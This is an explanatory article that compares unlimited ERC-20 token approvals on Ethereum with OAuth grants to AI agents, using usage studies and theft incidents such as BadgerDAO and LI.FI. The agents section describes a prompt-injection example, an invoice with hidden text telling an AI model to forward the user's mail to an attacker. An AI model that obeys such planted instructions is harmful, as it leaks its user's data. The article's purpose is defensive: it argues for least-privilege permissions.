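# What unlimited token approvals teach about permissions for AI agents

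## What does a token approval allow, and what is its equivalent for an AI agent?

A token approval is a permission on Ethereum, a public blockchain, that lets one address move tokens belonging to another. People give approvals so they can trade, lend or deposit tokens through an application. For years the usual approval had no limit on amount and no end date, and thieves exploited this.

People now give similar permissions to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that read mail, edit files, write code or pay for things on someone's behalf. An agent needs some access to be useful, and whoever grants it has to decide how much to give, how long it should last and how to revoke it. Ethereum users have been making the same decisions for about a decade, with real money at stake and every approval recorded on a public ledger. What does their record show about how designers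 of AI agents should limit the scope and duration of permissions, revoke them and show them to users?

### Accounts, wallets and tokens

Ethereum's ledger consists of accounts, each with an address. Whoever has the private key to a person's account can sign transactions, which are instructions that change the ledger. Every transaction costs a fee, called gas. A person uses an account through an app called a wallet. The tokens stay on the ledger, as ethereum.org's guide *Ethereum accounts* stresses, and the person holds only the key.

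Other accounts have no key because a program, called a smart contract, controls them. The program runs only when a transaction calls one of its functions. Another ethereum.org guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, uses Nick Szabo's comparison with a vending machine, where the right inputs guarantee a certain output without a shopkeeper. Interactions with a smart contract are irreversible, so there is no equivalent of a card chargeback.

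A token is a smart contract built around a table of addresses and balances. Owning 100 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, means that the USDC contract's table lists 100 next to the owner's address. USDC follows ERC-20, an interface that Vogelsteller and Buterin (2015) designed so that any wallet or exchange could handle any token.

### Swapping 100 USDC

Suppose Alice holds 5,000 USDC and wants to trade 100 of them for ether, Ethereum's own currency, on an exchange that runs as a smart contract. If she sent the 100 USDC directly to the exchange, it would not register her payment, because a contract cannot monitor incoming tokens, as the tutorial *ERC-20 Contract Walk-Through* explains. By June 2024, people had lost at least $83.7 million of tokens by sending them to contracts that could not handle them, according to ethereum.org's *ERC-20 Token Standard*. ERC-20 avoids this problem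 by letting the exchange collect the payment itself, through three functions of the token contract.

Alice first calls `approve(exchange, 100)` on the USDC contract, in a transaction that she pays gas for. The contract writes the number 100, called the allowance, into a second table, which has one entry for each pair of owner and spender. The exchange's address is now a spender.

Anyone can call `allowance(Alice, exchange)` for free to read the number back. The exchange can use this to check that Alice is ready to trade, and a thief can use it to look for accounts worth attacking.

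Alice then sends a second transaction to the exchange to request the swap. The exchange's contract calls `transferFrom(Alice, pool, 100)` on the USDC contract, where the pool is the address where the exchange keeps its USDC. The USDC contract lowers her balance to 4,900, credits the pool with 100 and cuts the allowance to zero. In return, the exchange's contract pays her in ether.

In the bare-bones code of ethereum.org's *Understand the ERC-20 token smart contract*, `transferFrom` checks only that the owner has enough tokens and that the caller has a large enough allowance. It doesn't check whether the transfer is for Alice's swap, so the spender could take the 100 USDC a year later, or in ten parts, without another signature from her. The spender also chooses the recipient. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a study of approvals on Ethereum, points out that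 an application can send approved tokens to arbitrary receivers.

An honest exchange draws on an allowance only when the token owner has asked for a trade. Only the exchange's own code enforces this limit; the USDC contract does not. Because a contract acts only when a transaction calls it, the spender's code determines who can trigger a draw and on what terms.

The `approve` function takes a spender and an amount. It has no field for an end date, a recipient or a purpose, so any unused amount stays available to the spender. To withdraw it, Alice calls `approve` again with an amount of zero, because each new call overwrites the old amount. She has to pay gas again for this call, according to *Ethereum Token Approvals Explained*, a guide by the wallet maker Ledger.

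Overwriting an allowance can also let the spender draw both the old amount and the new one. Suppose Alice has approved Bill to spend five tokens and wants to raise the limit to ten. Bill sees her pending transaction, pays a higher fee to withdraw five tokens before it goes through, and then withdraws ten more afterward, for fifteen in all. Vogelsteller and Buterin advise wallets to set an allowance to zero before setting a new one. Even then, the spender can draw on the old allowance until the ledger records the change to zero.

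Alice could also have given an unlimited approval by approving the largest number the contract can store, 2<sup>256</sup> − 1. Under OpenZeppelin's *ERC20*, a widely used implementation of the standard, `transferFrom` does not reduce an allowance of that size. After the swap, the exchange would still be able to transfer Alice's other 4,900 USDC and any USDC she received later, but none of her other tokens. Wang and colleagues classed 60% of the approvals they found up to July 2021 as unlimited.

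### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes AI agents as software that incorporates language models and can plan and execute actions autonomously. A language model on its own only produces output such as text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a function and its inputs. The program around the model then carries out the call.

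Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A service exposes its functions through an MCP server, and the agent's application contains an MCP client that lists the available tools and sends the calls. *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather` with the input "New York". The server returns the temperature and sky conditions as text, which the model reads before continuing its work. A call that sends an email or deletes a file has the same form, and the model chooses which tool to call and when.

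This arrangement is vulnerable to prompt injection. The model receives the user's request as text, and it receives the web pages, emails and files that the agent opens in the same form, so an attacker can put instructions in that material for the agent to follow. For example, an invoice in Alice's inbox might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward last month's mail to a certain address. The attacker doesn't need Alice's password or access to the agent's code.

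Ibrahim and Li argue that guardrails written into the prompt cannot reliably prevent this once an agent has powerful tools. They say the system around the model should instead enforce least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. If Alice's agent can read mail but cannot send anything, the invoice may still mislead it, but it can't leak her mail.

The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a swap. Alice knew before she signed that her trade needed exactly 100 USDC. Ibrahim and Li observe that nobody fully specifies an agent's behaviour in advance. In their example, a user asks an agent to write tests for a new feature. While working, the agent decides it needs a design document from a shared drive, and it later hands the finished code to a second agent that handles the repository. The drive and the repository have separate permission systems,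 and the user may not have thought of either.

### An OAuth grant, from consent screen to refresh token

Applications commonly use OAuth to access online accounts, and agents mostly do the same. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) presents the standard as a replacement for sharing passwords. A third party with the password had full access to the account indefinitely, and the owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other application that used it.

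Suppose Alice wants an agent to summarise her mail. The agent's application sends her browser to the mail provider's authorization server with a request for one or more scopes. A scope is a short string, such as `mail.read`, and the provider defines what it covers. Alice logs in with the provider, so the agent never handles her password, and a consent screen shows her the access requested. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the application with an authorization code, which works once and should expire within ten minutes.

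The application exchanges the code for an access token and, if the provider chooses to issue one, a refresh token. It attaches the access token to every request, and the mail server checks the token before returning any data. In OAuth's most familiar form, which MCP also uses, the access token is a bearer credential, which means that anyone who holds it can use it.

Access tokens are usually short-lived, and the one in Hardt's example lasts an hour. When it expires, the application sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. Alice doesn't have to do anything and normally won't notice. The one-hour limit applies only to each access token, and the grant behind it can last for months. Like an unspent token allowance, the grant is a standing permission that still works after the task is done.

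The authorization server is responsible for ending the grant. Providers commonly let users disconnect an application in their account settings. An application can also request cancellation of a token it no longer needs. Muonics' *Oauth Workgroup RFCs* summarises the companion standard for this request, which cancels that token and, where applicable, others from the same grant.

MCP reuses most of this process. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP client acts as the OAuth application and the MCP server takes the place of the mail server. The rules build on *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft by Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2025) that is due to replace the 2012 standard. The client must state which server it wants a token for, and a server must refuse any token meant for another, so a token taken from a calendar server should not work at a code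 host.

Clients should also request only the scopes they need. If a later call needs another scope, the server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope, and a client working for a user should then seek authorization for a new token. The new request also includes the scopes the client requested before, so the client tends to accumulate scopes over a long task. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that works on the protocol, notes that OAuth deployments were often designed for fairly short interactions, while agents' tasks can last longer and require more privileges along the way.

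Much of this is advice, and authorization as a whole is optional in MCP. A server that talks to the client through the local machine's standard input and output should skip OAuth and take its credentials from its environment, for example a key the user has stored there. MCP also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the application show the call's inputs first. It leaves the design of the interface to developers. Their choices affect many people, since monthly downloads of the main software kits were close to half a billion in July, according to the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026).

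### The two permissions side by side

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of a token approval is an OAuth grant. The agent's application corresponds to the exchange, and the mail server corresponds to the USDC contract, because each carries out the permitted requests and enforces the permission's limits.

| Feature | ERC-20 approval | OAuth grant to an agent's application |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission | The spender's address, usually a contract | The application that runs the agent |
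| Which actions it covers | Moving tokens, to any recipient | Whatever the provider includes in the scope, such as reading mail |
| On what objects | One kind of token in one owner's account | Often everything of one kind, such as the whole mailbox |
| Up to what amount | The number the owner approved, or no limit in practice | Basic OAuth has no field for an amount |
| Until when | No end date; it lasts until the spender uses it up or the owner overwrites it | Often about an hour for an access token; a refresh token can renew it until the grant ends |
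| Who can use a stolen copy | Nobody: there is nothing to copy, and only the spender's address can draw | Anyone, for a bearer access token; a refresh token may also require the application's own credentials |
| How the owner withdraws it | A new approval for zero, which costs gas | A request to the provider, usually through account settings |
| What the user sees | A wallet prompt for the approval, and no prompt when the spender draws | A consent screen listing the access requested; prompts for single tool calls depend on the application |

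ERC-20 approvals limit amounts more precisely than OAuth scopes do. If Alice approves 100 USDC, the token contract prevents the exchange from taking more, whereas `mail.read` lets an agent read any number of messages unless the provider supports a finer-grained alternative to plain scopes. OAuth is better at limiting time, because its access tokens can expire automatically. Neither has a standard field for the purpose of a permission, so neither the USDC contract nor the mail server can check whether the exchange or agent is using its access for the task Alice intended.

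The row on stolen copies can mislead, because an allowance is safe from copying but not from an attacker who finds a way to make the spender's contract call `transferFrom` in a way Alice didn't intend. Prompt injection works in much the same way. The agent keeps its access token, and the attacker steers how the agent uses it. A contract's code is on the ledger before Alice approves it, so a competent reader can work out what it can do with her tokens. An agent is harder to check beforehand, because what it does with her mailbox next week depends partly on emails that nobody has written yet.

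## Why did unlimited approvals become the default, and how much did they expose?

If Alice approves only the 100 USDC she is about to swap, she has to approve again before she can trade more, with another fee, another wallet prompt and another wait for the ledger to record the change. With an unlimited approval, she approves once, and each later swap of USDC on that exchange takes one transaction instead of two.

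### Fees, clicks and failed transactions

Ethereum charges more to set a new allowance than to change an existing one. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which compares predicted gas charges with real receipts, puts the charge at 20,000 units of gas when the previous allowance was zero and 2,900 when one amount replaces another. Looking up the allowance costs a further 2,100. A swap that uses up an exact approval returns the allowance to zero, so Alice would pay the higher charge each time she approved an exact amount.

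The dollar cost of storing the allowance depends on the price of gas, which rises when the network is busy. If ether costs $2,000, storing the allowance costs Alice $4.42 at 100 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and about four cents at 1 gwei. The rest of the transaction costs extra. According to *What is Token Allowance?*, a guide from the wallet maker Zerion, gas for a swap during the bull market could cost more than the amount people wanted to trade. People also saw the approval fee first and learned the total price of the swap only after granting the approval. Anyone who gave up then had already paid for an allowance, which stayed in place.

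Exact approvals can also be too small. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti et al., 2025), a study of flaws in contracts that hold approvals, gives the example of a lending contract that adds a 10% fee to each repayment. Someone who borrows 10 tokens has to return 11. If they approved exactly 10, the repayment would fail, because the token contract rejects any draw above the allowance. They would still pay gas for the failed transaction, and would need a new approval before trying again.

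Some services need an allowance before anyone knows when they will use it. In the same example, a lender keeps the tokens in their own account, and the platform moves them when a borrower appears. If the lender deposited the tokens in advance, an attack on the platform could take all of them. With an approval, the lender can revoke permission at the token contract even if the platform has stopped working. A standing approval can therefore be safer than a deposit, but it doesn't have to be unlimited, since a lender who offers 10 tokens needs an allowance of only 10.

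The wallet maker MetaMask defends unlimited approvals for Swaps, its built-in trading feature, on grounds of both safety and cost. The approval goes to MetaMask's own contract, which sits between the user and the exchanges that supply the tokens. MetaMask says security breaches at some of those exchanges have not affected Swaps users. An unlimited approval to a sound contract may well be safer than exact approvals to several weak ones, but the approval has no end date, and the contract has to stay sound for as long as it lasts. MetaMask's own *How to customize token approvals with a spending cap* warns that applications are rarely secure against every exploit and says it is safest never to grant an unlimited allowance.

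None of these reasons requires an unlimited amount. If Alice expects to trade about 1,000 USDC this month, one approval for 1,000 would cover ten swaps of 100 for a single fee, and the exchange could not move her other 4,000 USDC. But setting that limit requires asking her how much she expects to trade, which an application can avoid by requesting the largest possible number.

### Who wrote the request, and what users saw

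According to Wang and colleagues, the application fills in the spender, token and amount for Alice's approval, then sends the transaction to her wallet. The wallet displays it, and she confirms or rejects it. The application benefits from every step it removes because each extra prompt is another chance for Alice to give up, but the tokens at risk are hers.

An agent's developer is in a similar position when choosing which OAuth scopes to request. OAuth grants have no gas fees, but broad scopes still spare users repeated permission requests. That benefit may matter more for an agent, because people use agents so that they don't have to attend to each step.

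Wang and colleagues examined the interfaces of 22 applications and nine wallets. The applications held more than 80% of the money deposited in such services and received more than half of all approvals. All 22 applications requested an unlimited approval by default. Thirteen gave no explanation of the approval step and seven gave a partial one. Only two, the exchange Loopring and the investment service Yearn Finance, explained what the approval was for, showed that it was happening and made clear that a second transaction would follow.

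Wallets could have corrected this, because they are the last thing a user sees before signing. But four of the nine wallets, including Trust Wallet and Coinbase's wallet, did not show the spender, the token or the amount, and gave no explanation. Someone using Trust Wallet with Aave, a lending platform that then held $13 billion, could have approved an unlimited amount without seeing a number on either Aave or the wallet.

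Only five of the 31 interfaces let users change the amount: two applications (Bancor and KeeperDAO) and three wallets (MetaMask, imToken and Argent). A user of any other wallet generally had to accept the unlimited amount or not use the application.

Two applications requested approval for more than the amount they displayed. On Curve, an exchange for tokens that track the dollar, a user who wanted to trade 10 USDT saw a request that appeared to cover 10 USDT, but the transaction sent to the wallet approved an unlimited amount. Yearn did the same with an approval that appeared to cover 1 USDT. Yearn was also one of only two applications that fully explained approvals, so even an application that explained them well could display the wrong amount.

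Unlimited approval was already a familiar problem by August 2021, when *Tradeoff Between Convenience and Security*, a post by the security firm BlockSec, described it as something people had been discussing for a long time.

### How common unlimited approvals were

Wang and colleagues searched the whole Ethereum ledger up to 31 July 2021 and found 25.4 million approval transactions from 4.9 million accounts. They classed 15.2 million of these transactions (60%) as unlimited. Another 1.8% set the allowance to zero, and the remaining 38% set it to some other amount. About 60% of the accounts had given an unlimited approval at least once.

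The true share was probably higher, because the researchers counted an approval as unlimited only if the amount was the largest number the contract can store or the token's total supply. Another 23% of approvals were for more than 2<sup>248</sup> units, which is also far more than anyone holds. Including them would bring the share to about 83%.

Approvals grew quickly after Uniswap introduced the second version of its exchange in May 2020. The contract that carries out swaps there was the spender in 8.9 million approvals, 94% of them unlimited. It received 55% of all unlimited approvals on Ethereum. Among approvals to all other spenders, about 42% were unlimited under the strict definition. A different default at Uniswap could have changed the overall figures considerably.

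### What people did with their approvals

Wang and colleagues then studied what happened after people approved a spender. For ten widely used pairs of spender and token, such as Uniswap and USDT, they put each owner's approvals and the spender's withdrawals in chronological order. They sorted the resulting sequences, about 1.5 million, into five modes.

The researchers counted a sequence as good practice if the owner approved only the amount the spender then used, or revoked an unlimited approval after the spender's last withdrawal. In both cases the allowance ends at zero.

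| Mode | Share of sequences | What counted as good practice |
|---|---|---|
| One approval, one draw | 46% | The draw used up a limited approval exactly |
| One approval, several draws | 30% | The draws together used up a limited approval |
| One or more approvals, no draw | 20% | Nothing |
| Several approvals, then one draw | 1.8% | Nothing |
| A combination of these | 2.3% | The owner revoked an unlimited approval at the end, or the draws used up a limited one |

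Only 2,475 sequences (0.2%) met the standard, and nearly all of those were combinations. Of the 1.14 million sequences with a single approval and at least one draw, more than 99% began with an unlimited approval, so only 83 qualified.

The standard is strict in places. A person who approved 1,000 USDC and had spent 600 of it by July 2021 fails, although the exposure is modest. A person who revoked an approval before any tokens were spent also fails, because the researchers treated the fees as wasted. A more lenient count would still give a low figure, because so many sequences began with an unlimited approval.

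Most of the people concerned were using interfaces that filled in the unlimited amount and gave them no way to change it, so the 0.2% is not a measure of carelessness. Wang and colleagues suggest that unclear and inflexible interfaces may explain the result, but their data can't separate the effect of the interface from people's own preferences. That takes an experiment, such as the one in *Designing Wallet-Based User Intervention for Approval Phishing Mitigation* (Guan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested several wallet designs on 364 people. Participants whose wallet suggested a spending cap were significantly more likely to set one than those in the control group.

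### How much an approval exposes

A spender can never take more than the allowance, and can never take more than the owner has. Wang and colleagues call the smaller of these two numbers the RiskAmount, and calculate it for each combination of owner, spender and token:

RiskAmount = min(allowance, balance)

Suppose Alice has 5,000 USDC, swaps 100, and later receives another 20,000. The table shows her RiskAmount at each point for an exact approval, an approval for everything she holds at the time, and an unlimited approval.

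| Moment | Her balance | Approval for 100 | Approval for 5,000 | Unlimited approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the approval, before the swap | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| After the swap | 4,900 | 0 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| After she receives 20,000 more | 24,900 | 0 | 4,900 | 24,900 |

With the exact approval, the exchange could misuse at most 100 USDC, and only until the swap goes through. With the unlimited approval, the amount at risk grows to 24,900 USDC when the deposit arrives, without any action by Alice or the exchange. The approval for 5,000 USDC protects later deposits but not the money she already had.

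The amounts for different spenders can't be added together. If Alice has given unlimited approvals to three exchanges, each has a RiskAmount of 4,900 after her swap, but she can lose those 4,900 USDC only once. Each extra approval adds another contract whose failure could cost her the money.

Wang and colleagues also classified users of USDC, USDT and DAI, the three tokens people approved most often, by risk. They rated about 22% as high risk, because they had both an outstanding allowance and a balance, and 75% as low risk, because they had an allowance but no balance. Only 3% had no outstanding allowance and therefore no risk.

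"Low risk" is a misleading label for people who may use the account again. Their RiskAmount is zero only because they hold none of the token at that moment. The allowance remains, and the researchers point out that a malicious spender can take new tokens as soon as they arrive. The balance alone therefore doesn't show whether these users are at risk.

*Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) documents this after an attack on Unibot, a trading application, in October 2023. The owner of one wallet that the attacker had emptied bought the same token again and lost it 60 seconds later, then bought it once more and lost it after 84 seconds. The owner gave no new approval in either interval, so both transfers used the old one.

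In their full Unibot sample, tokens that arrived in an empty account were still exposed if the old allowance remained. This happened in five cases, and Unibot's contract drew on the old approval in four, including the two repurchases just described. In 71 other cases the allowance was already zero, and the contract drew nothing. All the cases come from one incident and some involve the same account, so they do not give a general rate of loss.

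The "high risk" label applies to anyone whose allowance and balance are both above zero, regardless of the amount exposed or how trustworthy the spender is. Most spenders never steal anything. Ruaro and colleagues searched 424,676 accounts that had received approvals, nearly all of them contracts, for one kind of flaw that lets an outsider direct the spender's withdrawals. They confirmed 410 as exploitable, or about one in a thousand. This count is a minimum, because their analysis timed out on some contracts and did not look for applications that were dishonest from the start.

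RiskAmount therefore measures how much an owner would lose if a particular spender failed, not how likely that is. For most of the 22%, the loss never happened. But an owner had little chance of knowing in advance which spender would fail, and the eight incidents that Wang and colleagues list include legitimate applications with flawed code as well as frauds.

### What changed after 2021

Approvals remained common in later counts, but none of these counts updates the 60% figure for Ethereum as a whole. Ruaro and colleagues found 78.6 million approvals up to March 2024. Comparing this with the earlier figure of 25.4 million overstates the growth, because they counted Approval events, which are log entries that token contracts write, while the earlier figure covers only transactions in which a person called `approve` directly.

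The number of Approval events can be much larger than the number of approvals people decide to grant, because some tokens also record an Approval event whenever a spender draws on an allowance. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* reports 1,444,195 Approval events in a little over four days in October 2026, or roughly 345,000 a day. When Sheng and colleagues checked 20 of these events for the Unibot token, 18 recorded spending and only two recorded new approvals.

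The best recent evidence on the size of allowances comes from the same researchers, who sampled approvals to six applications that suffered security incidents in 2023 and 2024. Of the 297 allowances that were above zero at the start, 269 (about 91%) were close to unlimited. These six applications are not a representative sample of Ethereum, and some of the approvals may have been years old, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a general move to exact amounts.

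Wallets have changed more clearly, though their help pages rarely date the changes. In a 2022 survey by Wang and colleagues, three of nine wallets let users edit the approval amount. MetaMask, one of the three, now prompts users to set a limit. They can type a number, press a button to fill in their current balance, or accept the application's suggestion. Zerion's *How to Set Your Token Allowances* describes a similar field with "unlimited" already filled in, so users who confirm without changing it still expose all their holdings of that token.

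Other companies have changed the default. Talisman's *Token Approvals* says that the Talisman wallet fills in the amount the user holds. Like the middle approval in Alice's table, this protects her later deposits, but a swap of 100 USDC still exposes the other 4,900. Matcha's *What are Token Allowances?* says that for trades between blockchains, the trading service by default requests only the amount the user wants to trade. It adds that most applications still ask for an unlimited amount.

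The default approvals in Swaps, MetaMask's trading feature, show how much the fee matters. MetaMask still fills in an unlimited amount on Ethereum itself, though users can override it. On layer-2 networks, which are cheaper blockchains built on top of Ethereum, it has switched to limited amounts because gas costs much less there. A limited approval still requires an extra click whenever it runs out, but MetaMask evidently considers that acceptable when the fee is small.

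## How were approvals already in place used to steal tokens?

Only the spender can draw on an allowance, so a thief who wants Alice's approved tokens has two options. They can get her to approve an address they control, either by building a fraudulent application or by altering the website of an honest one. Or they can exploit a flaw in the contract of an honest application she has already approved, so that the contract makes the transfer. Wang and colleagues sort the incidents they collected into these two groups.

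Either way, an approved spender calls `transferFrom`, so the token contract makes the transfer. The thief doesn't need to steal a private key or forge a signature.

Revoke.cash, which lets users view and cancel approvals and sells protection against approval theft, keeps a running list called *Approval Hacks & Exploits*. The list puts the total stolen since 2020 at more than $356 million, including money that attackers took from applications' own pools. Nearly a third of the total was stolen from BadgerDAO users in one incident.

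### BadgerDAO: an altered website

BadgerDAO lets people earn interest on wrapped bitcoin, a token that represents bitcoin on Ethereum, by depositing it in contracts called vaults. The attacker got in through Cloudflare, which delivered BadgerDAO's website to visitors, and didn't need a flaw in the vaults.

ForkLog's *BadgerDAO team reveals details of $121 million hack* (2021) summarises the team's post-mortem. Someone had registered Cloudflare accounts without the team's knowledge and created API keys, which are credentials that let a program control an account. In mid-September 2021 the developers finished registering one of these accounts because the screen didn't show that it already existed, and the attacker's key then worked. Cloudflare said nobody had compromised its systems.

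On 10 November the attacker used the key to add a script to the website. The script asked visitors to sign an extra approval, with the attacker's address as the spender. According to Microsoft's *Ice phishing on the blockchain* (2022), the script targeted only wallets with certain balances, and the attacker changed it from time to time. Rekt's *Badger* adds that the requests appeared while people were making deposits or claiming rewards, when they expected a wallet prompt. They were on the real site, so checking the web address would not have helped.

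Microsoft calls this technique ice phishing. The attacker gets the owner to sign an approval instead of stealing the owner's private key. The request only has to differ from a legitimate one in the spender's address, which wallets typically displayed as a 42-character string. Users had no easy way to tell whether that address belonged to the application or to a thief.

For the next three weeks, the attacker collected approvals without using them, except for one transfer on 21 November that may have been a test. The withdrawals began at 00:48 UTC on 2 December, and within ten hours the attacker had taken tokens from almost 200 accounts. TRM Labs' *TRM Investigates* reports that a single transaction took more than 900 wrapped bitcoin, worth about $50 million. The owner of those tokens had signed an unlimited approval about six hours earlier.

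BadgerDAO could stop the theft only because its vault tokens had a pause switch in their own `transferFrom` function, a feature that Rekt calls unusual. The team began pausing contracts at 03:14, and some of the attacker's later transfers failed. The post-mortem put the amount taken at $130 million, but about $9 million of that was still in the vaults and recoverable, according to CoinDesk (2021), so the net loss was about $121 million. Revoke.cash lists $111 million, apparently because it subtracts the $9 million from a total that already excluded it.

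Before the main theft, a user had reported a suspicious approval request in BadgerDAO's chat channel. The approvals were also visible on the public ledger, and they were unusual because people were approving an ordinary account with a private key, whereas an application's spender is normally a contract. Microsoft later wrote a detector for this pattern. It would have raised an alert on 20 November, twelve days before the main theft, if it had been running at the time.

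Other applications were fraudulent from the start. UniCat promised high returns on deposits of UNI, the Uniswap exchange's token. Its operators used a backdoor in the contract, a function named `setGovernance`, to call `transferFrom` on users' tokens. An unlimited approval let them take even UNI that the owner had never deposited. Wang and colleagues report a loss of more than $140,000, which they date to September 2020 in their text but to 5 October in their table.

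### Furucombo: an exploited contract

Furucombo let people combine several steps, such as borrowing, swapping and lending, into one transaction. Users approved its main contract to spend their tokens, often without a limit. The contract carried out the steps using services on a trusted list, which included the lending platform Aave.

Wang and colleagues trace the attack of 27 February 2021 to a setup error. While moving to a new version of an Aave service, Furucombo's developers forgot to initialise the address of the contract that held the service's code. The attacker supplied the address of a malicious contract instead. Furucombo's contract accepted the malicious contract as a new version of Aave and ran its code with Furucombo's permissions. When that code called `transferFrom`, each token contract received the call from Furucombo's address, found a valid allowance and sent the owner's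 tokens to the attacker.

Revoke.cash's *Furucombo Hack* puts the loss at $14 million in 21 different tokens, slightly below the $15 million that Wang and colleagues give. The attacker sent the proceeds through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money came from. About an hour after the attack began, Furucombo removed Aave from its list of trusted services, which blocked the next attempt. Furucombo later gave victims a claim on 5 million of its own tokens, paid out over 360 days.

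The victims' earlier approvals were enough for the theft, so they did not have to visit a website or sign anything that day. An audit had not protected them. Rekt's *Furucombo* reports that the auditor, Haechi, said its work had covered the main contract but not the exploit that compromised it.

A flawed contract can transfer approved tokens for anyone who knows how to trigger the flaw, including people trying to help. In June 2020 the exchange Bancor found that anyone could call a transfer function in its new contract. Its team used the function to move about $455,000 of users' tokens to safety. The token contracts could not distinguish the team from automated trading programs, which copied the method and took another $135,000.

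### The confused deputy

Ruaro and colleagues describe this kind of attack as a confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

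Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare had authorised it to write statistics, and the customer had authorised it to write debugging output, but the compiler could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file.

Ruaro and colleagues give an example of a lending contract with the same problem. Alice approves the contract for 100 tokens and offers to lend 10. The contract's `execute` function forwards any instruction to any other contract, and the developers forgot to restrict who can use it. Eve calls `execute` with the token contract's address and the instruction `transferFrom(Alice, Eve, 90)`. Eve has no allowance, but the transfer succeeds because the lending contract has one and makes the call. Eve receives 90 tokens that Alice never offered to lend.

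One remedy is for the contract to check every instruction before forwarding it. Hardy considered a similar check for the compiler but thought it unpromising, because Tymshare would have had to update the compiler whenever it added another sensitive file. Checking instructions against a list of permitted destinations can also fail. Rubic, a trading service, kept a list of exchanges that its contract was allowed to call, and mistakenly included the USDC token contract. In December 2022 an attacker used that entry to make Rubic's contract call `transferFrom` on USDC, and took about $1.5 million from Rubic's users.

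Hardy proposed using capabilities instead, which are references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. Customers would pass the compiler a capability for their own output file, and the compiler would use it to write there. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

A token contract keeps a record of each spender's ERC-20 allowance, so anyone who can control the spender's call to the contract can choose which approving holder's tokens to move. In the same way, prompt injection turns an AI agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

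### Exploits from 2024 to 2026

LI.FI, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, suffered the same kind of attack twice. In March 2022 an attacker made its contract transfer about $600,000 in tokens that users had approved it to move. LI.FI responded by restricting the contract to calling exchanges that LI.FI had approved. In July 2024 it added a module to the contract without that check. LI.FI's *Security Incident Report 16th July* attributes the omission to one person's error in overseeing the deployment. An attacker began using the module within minutes of its going live and took about $11.6 million from 153 users' wallets.

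Users who approved LI.FI before July 2024 could not have found this flaw by reading the code, because the code did not contain it yet. An approval applies to an address, and some developers can change the code at that address without asking users to approve it again.

The attack affected limited approvals as well as unlimited ones, contrary to LI.FI's report. The security blog Audit Your Contracts checked the ledger in *LI.FI Bridge Hack could have been $24.5M USD!* and found that 41 of the 78 accounts that lost USDC on Ethereum had given limited approvals. One owner had approved 400,000 USDC about eight days before the attack and lost an entire balance of $195,504. Verichains' *LIFI Attack* more accurately describes the victims as people who had approved more than necessary.

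The attack on SwapNet in January 2026 depended on users changing a safer default. SwapNet was one of the services that the trading application Matcha Meta used to carry out trades. Revoke.cash explains that, by default, users approved a separate contract, which let a service such as SwapNet use the approval for only one trade. Users who turned this setting off approved SwapNet directly, often without a limit. A flaw in SwapNet's contracts then let anyone transfer those users' tokens.

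Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* reports 18 victims and $13.43 million in losses, $13.34 million of it from one user. Matcha Meta thinks the attacker was waiting for a large balance to become vulnerable. The first theft came 12 blocks, or about 24 seconds, after one did on the layer-2 network Base. SwapNet took 45 minutes to pause its contracts on Base, and by then the attacker had stolen from the other 17 users. Users who had kept the default setting lost nothing, and Matcha Meta has since removed the option to turn it off.

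Approvals can also remain in force after the company or project that asked for them shuts down. BarnBridge, an investment service, shut down in 2023, but its contracts and its users' approvals stayed on the ledger. A vote under the project's governance rules could still decide who controlled the contracts. In July 2026 an attacker cheaply bought control of the vote, took over the contracts and drained about $777,000 of USDC from wallets with leftover approvals.

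Multichain, another service for moving tokens between blockchains, also shut down in 2023. Attackers had exploited a flaw in its contracts in January 2022, and nobody could repair them. Revoke.cash reports that thieves were still emptying wallets with old Multichain approvals in 2026. Estimates of the loss differ widely. Wang and colleagues give $44.5 million, while Revoke.cash says attackers drained about $5.5 million and kept about $3 million after rescues and negotiated returns. Revoke.cash's later figure is probably better because it separates the money drained from the amount recovered, but recoveries can't explain the gap between the two estimates.

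### What an exact approval would have changed

An exact approval fully protects a user only after the spender has used it up, so it protects less if the user has approved the wrong spender or has not yet made the intended trade.

| Case | What owners wanted to do | Would an exact approval have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| BadgerDAO, 2021 | Deposit tokens or claim rewards | No. The attacker's request was separate from the approval for the deposit. Capping it would have reduced the loss, and rejecting it would have prevented the loss |
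| UniCat, 2020 | Deposit some of their UNI | Only in part. It would have protected UNI they had not deposited |
| Furucombo, 2021 | Complete a combined transaction | Yes, for anyone whose transaction had used up the allowance |
| Multichain, from 2022 | Move tokens to another blockchain | Yes, once the tokens had moved |
| LI.FI, 2024 | Move or swap tokens | Yes, if the transfer had used the full amount. Limited approvals with an unused remainder were still exposed |
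| SwapNet, 2026 | Make a trade | Yes, after the trade. Before it, the approved amount was still exposed |
| BarnBridge, 2026 | Deposit USDC to earn interest | Yes, if the deposit had used the full amount |

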